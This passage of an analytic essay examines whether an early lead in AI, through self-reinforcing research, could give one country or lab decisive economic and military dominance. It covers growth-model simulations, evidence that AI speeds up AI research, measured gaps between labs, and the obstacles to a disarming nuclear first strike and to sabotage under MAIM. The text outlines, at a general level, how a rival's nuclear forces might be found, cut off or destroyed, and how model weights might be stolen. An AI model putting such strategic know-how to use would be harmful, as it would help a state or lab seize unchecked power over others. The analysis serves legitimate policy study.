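| Parameter set | Plentiful hardware: βρ against λx·λz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625: gaps close | 0.0005 against 0.06: gaps close |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225: gaps widen | 0.010 against 0.015: gaps close |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04: gaps widen | 0.09 against 0.02: gaps widen |

The "stable gap" depends on scarce hardware and would widen if hardware were plentiful. Even with scarce hardware, raising μ from 0.05 to about 0.065 would make it widen. In Sytsma's calibration, that is roughly the difference between spending 5% and 6.5% of national income on AI infrastructure. Both figures are far above the few tenths of a percent of world output that went into cloud infrastructure in late 2025. Even when the gap closes, it can do so very slowly. With these numbers, the log gap eventually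 shrinks by only about 2% a year, so it takes a little over 30 years to halve, and the follower would remain well behind for a generation.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true parameter values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about 21% of them, the gaps were on course to close. In about 51%, the leader's income per person reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, which takes a growth rate about 26 percentage points higher than the follower's for the whole period. The remaining 28% also met the conditions for a widening gap, but in most of these the gap was still small after 20 years. The leader was about 30% richer on average, a smaller difference than many between rich countries today.

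The length of the head start had almost no effect on whether the gaps closed, because neither condition in the equations contains the size of the lead. Gaps closed in 20% to 24% of runs, whether the leader started three months or two years ahead. A longer head start did make hundredfold gaps more common. With fast investment, they occurred in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a two-year one. If the model is right, governments that count the months of their lead are focusing on the less important number.

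Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it through income reinvested in hardware, and only two through the loop between users and better AI alone. Sytsma explains that as deployment grows, a hardware shortage usually limits this loop, and the leader's advantage then depends on how much it invests.

He also tested whether the follower could stop the process once the leader was five times richer. The tougher of two policies, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that keep the leader from turning its income into more hardware. Its strong version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of the cases with it, where the average delay was a little over a year. The milder policy, keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevented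 the gap in less than 1% of the self-reinforcing cases. When strong denial began at an early stage, it prevented the gap in about a quarter of them.

### How much of the result is assumption

These results depend heavily on the range for λx. Sytsma drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the simulations assumed self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx), and all of those were bound to diverge. The simulations therefore cannot be evidence that self-reinforcement is likely, and Sytsma doesn't present them as forecasts.

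The separate rates for positive and negative λx are more informative than the overall figure. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of these, or 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the 1,500 or so with a negative λx, only 82 did, or about 5%. Readers can weight these rates by how likely they think self-reinforcement is. Someone who gives it a 10% chance and accepts everything else in the model should expect a hundredfold gap with a probability of about 0.10 × 78% + 0.90 × 5%, or roughly 12%. The result depends almost entirely on whether λx is positive, which is what people debating the race disagree about.

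Sytsma derives the top of the range from Eth and Davidson's estimates and some rough guesses. He assumes that automation makes software progress four times faster for the leader only, that half of software progress matters for overall quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after the follower copies the leader. With software now growing at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year, this gives 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. But this is a fixed rate at which the leader pulls away, while λx is a rate that rises with the gap. The two are equal only when the technology gap is exactly 1, a ratio of about 2.7.

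The distinction matters because a lead grows very quickly when λx is positive. The gaps are logarithms, so each time a gap doubles, the ratio between leader and follower is squared. At a λx of 0.5, and without any other feedback, a twofold lead in technology becomes fourfold in 1.4 years, 16-fold in 2.8 and 256-fold in 4.2. Real followers might try harder, or find more worth copying, the further behind they fall. Sytsma notes that with this added to the model, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever.

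Denial policies also fail partly because of the model's assumptions. Even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06, so it can't make a λx of 0.3 negative. A policy that did more to slow the leader's research, or that helped the follower obtain it, would do better in the model. The model is convincing in general that restricting chips and markets does little against an advantage that comes from research, but the 12% figure depends on how strong Sytsma assumed the policy to be.

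The model also treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labor, so adding AI keeps raising output even if the number of workers doesn't grow. If some work still needs people, extra AI adds less and the income gap may open more slowly. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive advantage remains possible. He also assumes that the AI stays under its owners' control. The argument for domination by a state depends on that premise, and the model can't support it. The model leaves out alliances and most political reactions. Its two sides are whole economies, so a result about the leading bloc does not carry over to the leading lab, whose closest rival may be in the same city and hiring from the same pool of people.

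### Whether the feedback has started

AI is already speeding up AI research considerably. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

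Doubling in seven months is fast, but it measures tasks, and the tasks that agents still fail can hold up research. More work by agents doesn't necessarily produce more discoveries either, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out about an earlier set of OpenAI's figures. The number of experiments per active experimenter hit a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown substantially, and nobody could say how much of the increase came from the agents. The agents also use a lot of compute themselves. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, so Eth and Davidson's compute bottleneck is already a practical concern.

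These figures are also weak evidence about the race because they describe only one company. The Rundown AI noted that OpenAI's earlier report included no controlled comparison with competitors, and a 46% success rate doesn't put OpenAI ahead if its rivals' agents do just as well.

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, gives a more dramatic sign of acceleration. OpenAI published the loss for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the data for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that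 a typical model gives to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

This could be the start of the loop that Eth and Davidson describe, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, calls a duller explanation the hypothesis to beat. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026. A model known as Spud put two years of research into use at once, and larger training runs followed, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. The sharp bend in the curve would then come from ordinary human research arriving late. gw does not claim to know this is true, but it fits the timing, and it would mean that OpenAI was partly catching up with where it should have been.

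Loss is also a poor way to tell who is ahead, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A rival could be behind on loss and still have the better model. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, says he would like developers to compare themselves by loss. Anthropic responded in December by publishing its own loss curve next to OpenAI's. Loss falls over time in both, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

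The best evidence that the feedback is real comes from Anthropic. The company recently told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. After reading METR's investigation of the company, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it had already crossed the threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This claim is much stronger than anything in OpenAI's task figures and deserves to be taken seriously, but it concerns one lab's speed and doesn't establish how far that lab is from the next one.

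In Sytsma's terms, a lab can speed up enormously while λx remains negative, because λx describes the gap between labs. If AI researchers help both labs, the labs are like Kokotajlo's two cars with the same wind behind them. Some of that help is for sale, in the form of public models that competitors can use as well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested such models and found that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. A lab that keeps its best model to itself has an advantage only until its rivals build one as good.

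OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading labs, seem to have traded the lead recently rather than moved further apart. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist looks at each lab's scores separately on a widely used capability index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which put it ahead of everyone else for a while. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Because Anthropic had been improving slightly faster to begin with, it caught up and took the lead. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's speed-up, but nostalgebraist suspects it came from the same advance in reinforcement learning that had sped up OpenAI a year earlier. Either way, OpenAI's lead didn't last, even though it had improved much faster than Anthropic for about a year.

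## How long leads in AI have lasted

Since 2024, most measured leads in AI have lasted between two and ten months. The range is wide because the length of a lead depends on who is behind, which test is used and even the day of the measurement. Many of the figures compare closed models with open-weight ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures also roughly show how far China is behind the United States.

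### The gap between open and closed models

A common way to measure how far an open-weight model trails closed models is to find the first day a closed model scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that puts models from different years on one scale, counting only closed models that the public could use. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On the day their weights came out, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

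This kind of lag grows by a day every day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind a month later, although neither model had changed. China therefore looks closer when the lag is measured just after a Chinese release than when it is measured just before one.

The method also measures only how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with a score of 368, and nobody knows when an open model will match it. If the follower is improving more slowly than the leader, that will take longer than 93 days.

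The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag for these models of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The four-month lag amounts to 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

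### Why the gap depends on the benchmark

The measured gap between DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, and closed models depends heavily on the test. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used a general index and found the smallest gap on record. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, used benchmarks in five domains and found a gap more than three times as long. The UK's AI Security Institute tested only cybersecurity and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reported a longer gap on simulated attacks than on short tasks.

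| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Months behind |
|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 |
| 70 short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | 5 |
| Simulated attack on a company network (AISI) | more than 7 |
| Benchmarks in five domains (CAISI) | about 8 |

One reason for the differences is that developers can train for a test. Z.ai trained its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity tasks, and the model then scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security holes. That beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI's broader cybersecurity index puts the same model six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the model's score on the index as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), though they warn that some scores rest on only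 a few tests.

*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compared open and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Developers have not seen the private questions, so they cannot train on them. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The difference of about four months is as large as Epoch AI's estimate of the entire gap between open and closed models for early 2026.

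Long tasks also tend to widen the gap, because errors add up. AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake would finish 72% of its attempts, while one that is right 95% of the time would finish only 19%. The two would look nearly equal on a test of single steps. On AISI's short tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, but on the long attack it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it.

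In July 2026, Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* put the Chinese model four months or more behind the leading American models overall, with six as the best guess. Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on a general index, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, as Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports. The evidence favors Mowshowitz's estimate, at least for work that a model has to carry through to the end. When the British and American institutes jointly asked models to turn 41 software flaws into full attacks, the leading American models succeeded 20 times and Kimi K3 never did. On the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American leaders step 28.5, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

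Even the models with the highest ECI scores can fall short on real work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave them and four other models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A month earlier, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead on similar tasks with 65%. That round had only 11 tasks, so two more failures could have lowered either model's score by as much as 18 points and broken the tie.

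A lab whose model ranks first overall can also be behind in particular fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, but found it weak at software engineering. The abilities that speed up AI research matter most in the race to superintelligence, and a general index may measure them badly.

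### Changes of first place

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much closer to one another than to the open labs. In late 2025 all three released flagship models within a little over three weeks: Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24 and GPT-5.2 on December 11. Their order kept changing in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Position |
|---|---|---|
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Closest Google came to the frontier until October |
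| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | First public model at Ergo's level on Raschka's chosen index |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | First public model at Kimi K3.1 Pro's level on the same index |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | First on the ECI |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Level with Fable 5.1 on the ECI |
| By October 23 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Tied with GPT-6 Astra for first on the ECI |
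| About November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | First on Raschka's chosen index on December 3 |
| By November 26 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | First on GDPx, roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the ECI |

The margins between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were small. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra initially led by 166 to 164 on the ECI, which is a lead of about one month if 8 points are worth about four months. Fable 5.1 was still ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) points out that many comparisons used an outdated version of another popular index, on which Anthropic won by 66 to 61. The two models tied at 53 on the current version.

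### How rivals catch up

The easiest way to catch up is to read what others have published. Some Chinese labs started building large models only after DeepSeek had shown what it could do, and many got close to the best open models within six months, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. They could study DeepSeek's papers and download its model weights. This brought them level with other open labs, but not with the labs that had the best closed models.

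A follower can get closer to a closed model through distillation, which means sending the model a large number of questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. This needs only ordinary customer access, and it is cheap because the rival has already paid to find out what a good answer looks like. Mowshowitz considers Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled". He thinks it is closer to the frontier in its later training than in its pretraining, and that its benchmark scores probably exceed its practical ability. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that had copied another's answers without learning everything behind them. A follower can't start distilling until the rival offers its model to customers, so distillation by itself tends to keep the follower one release behind.

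When researchers change employers, they take knowledge that never appears in papers, including which experiments failed. How many months this saves the new employer is hard to estimate, but such moves can create a serious competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later the two companies were alternating in first place.

A lab could lose its lead overnight if someone stole its model's weights. In 2023 the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked onto the internet about a week after the company began sharing them with researchers. A thief would get a finished model but not the skill to build the next one, and would need enough chips to run it. There is little public evidence about theft from frontier labs, partly because a successful thief has good reason to keep it secret.

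Finally, when a lab sells a new kind of model, rivals learn that it can be built, even if the lab keeps the method secret. They can then invest in an approach without fearing that it is a dead end. DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, about four months after OpenAI released its first, o1-preview. Open models lagged for longer on harder tests, though. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, another LessWrong post, found that 11 months after o1-preview's release, open models had still not matched its advance on the post's chosen tasks.

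### How leaders stay ahead

Raschka notes that labs may have reached their scores earlier with private models, so the gap between public models can understate the real one. If an American lab holds a model back for three months and a Chinese lab releases its own at once, a measured lead of three months is actually a lead of six. Shorter delays are routine. For example, Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 13 days before releasing it to the public. Axios reports that some American labs have slowed releases because of security risks while Chinese labs push ahead, although Z.ai also limited GLM-5.3 to selected partners at first.

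Compute should be an even bigger advantage. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a lab with a tenth of the compute should be about a year behind. Yet yaroslavvb put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind. The comparison is rough, because labs use much of their compute to serve customers rather than train models. It still suggests that followers make up most of the shortfall with efficient methods and distillation, or that the index makes them look closer than they are, or probably both.

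The United States tries to preserve its advantage in compute by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. According to research summarized by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply. But some chips get past the controls, and trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia. That is tiny compared with what the big American companies invest, but it could matter a lot to labs with much less to spend. The controls have applied in some form since 2022, so nearly all the measured gaps already include their effect, and nobody knows how much shorter the gaps would be without them.

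Keeping methods secret also protects a lead, and even labs that publish their models' weights do it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. Rivals can run and modify such a model, but they still have to work out how to make a better one.

### Whether automated research will make leads last

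This record may be a poor guide to future leads, because people did most of the research behind it. If AI takes over the research, a lead of a few months could matter much more. Mowshowitz makes this point about Kimi K3, which is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, "but the months are denser now".

If AI progress sped up, a lead of the same number of months would mean a larger gap in capability. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, using METR's data on how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month and the lag stayed the same, closed models could handle tasks about 21 times as long.

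In 2026, as AI did more and more of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies kept overtaking each other, and Google got closer to both. This is decent evidence that a lab won't leave the others behind just by being the first to automate some of its research. It is weaker evidence about full automation, which no lab has reached yet.

The objection applies more strongly to labs further back. Their models may soon handle tasks as long as those today's research agents can manage, but Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined work in Epoch AI's October test. A lab with a tenth of the compute can also run only about a tenth as many agents of the same kind. Chinese labs could therefore stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in ability.

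Automating AI research could also make it harder for anyone to catch up. If a lab kept its best model private, rivals could not distill it and might not know it existed. With fewer people doing the research, fewer could take its secrets to a competitor. The lab could then hold a lead for longer than any lab has so far, but it would lose the sales that help pay for its chips. Theft would also become more valuable, because the stolen weights would contain the automated researchers.

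## Whether a lead in AI becomes power over others

A country that built superintelligence first and kept its lead would still have to turn better software into power over rivals who can fight back. Becoming much richer than they are would not be enough if they could still destroy its cities. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, including China and Russia, so the leader's dominance would depend largely on whether superintelligence could make those weapons useless.

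### From better AI to a disarmed rival

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a lead in AI could become power over others. At the pace of research he expects from automated scientists, the armies of the twentieth century would have gone from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, and to nuclear missiles a couple of years later. Once robots can then do physical work, he thinks the leader's economy could plausibly grow by tens of percent a year. An economy growing at 30% a year becomes nearly 14 times as large in a decade, while one growing at 3% becomes only about a third larger.

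The leader would then have to take away its rival's secure second strike, which is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed three ways to do this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The leader could destroy the weapons before the rival launches them, cut the rival's leaders off from their forces, or shoot the missiles down. Each takes equipment as well as intelligence, and the rival can respond with countermeasures, many of which the political scientist James Fearon also describes in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

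| Step | What the leader needs | What the rival can do |
|---|---|---|
| Invent new weapons | Laboratories, prototypes and test ranges | Steal the designs |
| Find every submarine and mobile launcher | Satellites, and sensors across tens of millions of square miles of ocean | Use decoys, jam signals, hide launchers in tunnels or under netting |
| Destroy them all at once | Missiles or drones within reach of every target | Spread the weapons out and keep moving them |
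| Cut off the command system | Secret, lasting access to heavily protected networks | Disconnect networks, keep backups, give submarine commanders orders in advance |
| Shoot down the remaining missiles | Radars and huge numbers of interceptors | Launch more missiles and decoys, or deliver bombs by sea |

Aschenbrenner thinks a leader might not need the whole list. In the version of the argument where a lead of months is decisive, the first superintelligences might win through hacking that shuts down a rival's military, a modest drone swarm that threatens to kill every enemy leader, or new biological weapons. These methods need far fewer factories, but it isn't clear that they would prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain the prime minister's orders to retaliate if a nuclear strike destroys the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand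 to retaliate automatically if the country's leadership appeared to be gone.

### Factories and time

Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm is of no military use until the drones are built. Fearon points out that building them takes factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions by people who have conflicting interests and don't share all they know. An army then has to make thousands more decisions as it learns to fight with the new weapon. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will do the building. That would remove some of the human delays, but people would still have to build the first generation of robots.

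The country with the best AI may also not be the best at building things. Aschenbrenner himself notes that China added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he expects it could outbuild the United States. If industrial production decides the contest, China might turn AI into weapons faster than the leader despite being slightly behind in software.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the same argument about China, warning that Chinese projects with a lead in AI could militarily dominate democracies, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that drones also require minerals, energy, engineers and supply lines, and asks which capability China would lead in, by how much and for how long. China would gain a serious advantage from being able to hack American weapons in ways the United States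 could neither detect nor counter, but not from a higher place on a general ranking of models.

Some of the steps need little construction, which makes them quicker to take and easier to hide. Intelligence agencies already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can read, so better AI could suddenly make the existing data much more useful. Winter-Levy points out that rivals might not notice this, whereas they would notice a country filling the ocean with sensors or building a vast missile defense. But after finding a rival's launchers, an attacker would still have to destroy them. Fearon expects that a cyberattack on a command system would disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

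### What a first strike would have to achieve

Submarines are the hardest part of the problem. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

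An attacker would also have to find nearly all of a rival's weapons at the same moment. Suppose the rival has 100 submarines and mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% each, it rises to about 90%, which leaves about a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. In practice the outcomes would not be independent, because one convincing type of decoy could spoil many attacks at once and one breakthrough in sensors could expose every submarine.

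No one could rehearse such an attack. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate the odds of success for thousands of uncertain steps that nobody has ever tried together. A superintelligence could simulate them, but the simulation would depend on what it knew about a rival trying to mislead it. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to have located all of China's nuclear weapons, and would then risk the country by acting on that claim. A president might if the AI had been right about everything else for years, but a three-month lead would be too short to build that record.

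Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute between academics, who mostly think that a few surviving nuclear weapons are enough to deter an attack, and supporters of "damage limitation", who see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If the second group is right, AI could make the leading country's threats to escalate more believable, and so increase its power, well before AI made a first strike safe.

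Small failures are also a problem for missile defense. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99% of which Israel and its allies intercepted. At that rate, three would get through, and if they carried nuclear warheads, the defender could lose three cities. Long-range missiles are also much harder to stop, because they travel at 20 times the speed of sound and decoys are often far cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Robot factories could lower the cost, but even a perfect shield would not stop a bomb that arrived by another route. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon adds that smugglers get huge volumes of drugs past border controls and might do the same with small nuclear devices.

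The best reply to Fearon is that the countermeasures take time too. Winter-Levy's test is whether AI produces military advantages faster than rivals can adapt. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea, and the Soviet Union was slow to fix this. Even then, the Navy never came close to being able to destroy them all. A very fast intelligence explosion could open a wider gap. But many of the defenses, such as nets over roads, fake launchers and faster trucks, are cheap and need no advanced AI.

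A superintelligence might also use methods that nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a comparison with the conquistadors and the Aztecs, although Cortés also had the help of many thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic. Fearon objects that if an AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy can be shown to work against it, but he concedes that effective mind control would defeat nuclear deterrence. We can't be certain that deterrence will hold against unknown methods, but their possibility gives little reason to expect that a particular lead will break it.

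If deterrence holds, even an enormous economic advantage gives a country only limited control over its rivals. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, according to Winter-Levy, yet they have failed to make it give up its nuclear weapons. The hundredfold income gap in Sytsma's simulations would make one bloc's economy only 100 times as large as another's if their populations were similar. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by running a greater risk of nuclear war. North Korea is an imperfect example, because it could devastate Seoul with ordinary artillery and survived for half a century before its first nuclear test. But its defiance is hard to explain if wealth alone gives a country control over others.

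Countries without nuclear weapons have less protection. Fearon expects that the first armies to exploit AI well could seize some territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. The leader in AI could therefore gain a great deal of power over much of the world and still be unable to dominate China, Russia or the United States.

### Rivals who see defeat coming

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent soon is dangerous while it still has it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, explains why using an older theory of Fearon's. War is costly, so two rational states should prefer a deal that reflects their relative strength. But a state that is about to become much stronger cannot convincingly promise to honor the deal once it has done so.

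Suppose that each side has an even chance of winning a war today, and that fighting would do each side damage equal to a tenth of what is at stake. War is then worth 50% − 10% = 40% of the stakes to either side. If the follower expects only a 5% chance of winning once its rival has superintelligence, it will want a permanent guarantee of at least 40% of the stakes, which nobody can enforce. It may therefore prefer to fight now. If the war is nuclear and the damage rises to 60%, fighting is worth 50% − 60% = −10%, which is worse than losing everything at stake without a fight. A small attack on data centers is more tempting than an all-out war, provided that it stays small.

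Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, based a theory of deterrence on this in 2025. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, they argue, its rivals will sabotage the project before it is finished, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centers if necessary. They consider sabotage relatively easy and think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

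MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction in that a state has to sabotage its rival's project before it succeeds, rather than wait for an attack and then retaliate. The state must recognize the project in time, be able to stop it and be willing to risk the response. Rendall and colleagues see problems with all three. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They still think either country might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

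Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sympathetic to MAIM because it would slow both sides down, though they expect it to delay advanced AI rather than stop it permanently. They also think it could become dangerous if labs learned to protect themselves against hacking and other covert sabotage, because missile strikes would then be the only credible threat left. Better security, which makes a lead last longer by preventing theft, could therefore make war more likely.

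An article from the Lowy Institute rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. It argues that if the first AGI gives its owner a near-permanent monopoly, each side has an incentive to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other can. The article calls this the "suicide region", where both governments know that the technology is dangerous but fear coming second more. The argument is better evidence of what governments might do if they believed the first AGI would bring dominance. It can't be evidence that the first AGI would do so, because it assumes this dominance, which Fearon disputes.

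A state that is falling behind would sabotage the leader according to MAIM, but speed up its own AI development according to the Lowy argument. Its choice probably depends on whether it can see and reach the leader's data centers. If it can do neither, it can still speed up or try to steal the model.

### The American nuclear monopoly

A country that disarmed all its rivals would still have to use its position to gain power over them. The Institute for Law & AI imagines the only remaining nuclear power demanding tribute or annexing large parts of the globe. The United States was the only nuclear power from its first test on July 16, 1945, until the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. That lead of just over four years is several times as long as any recent lead in AI.

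The American nuclear monopoly did not bring domination. In 1948, while the monopoly was intact, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and the United States responded by flying in supplies. American officials had seriously discussed building up the arsenal and then threatening a first strike, according to Dialogue Review. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) acknowledges that the monopoly brought great international influence. But an arms race followed, and during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

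The United States lacked the means and the will. In 1947 it had only about a dozen bombs, each far weaker than later ones, and Soviet defenses could have shot down many of the bombers. Winter-Levy says its leaders also did not think the public would tolerate a surprise attack, and they did not want to start another war. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a discussion on LessWrong, argues that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the values of whoever holds it. A government willing to kill millions might have gained more from the same few bombs.

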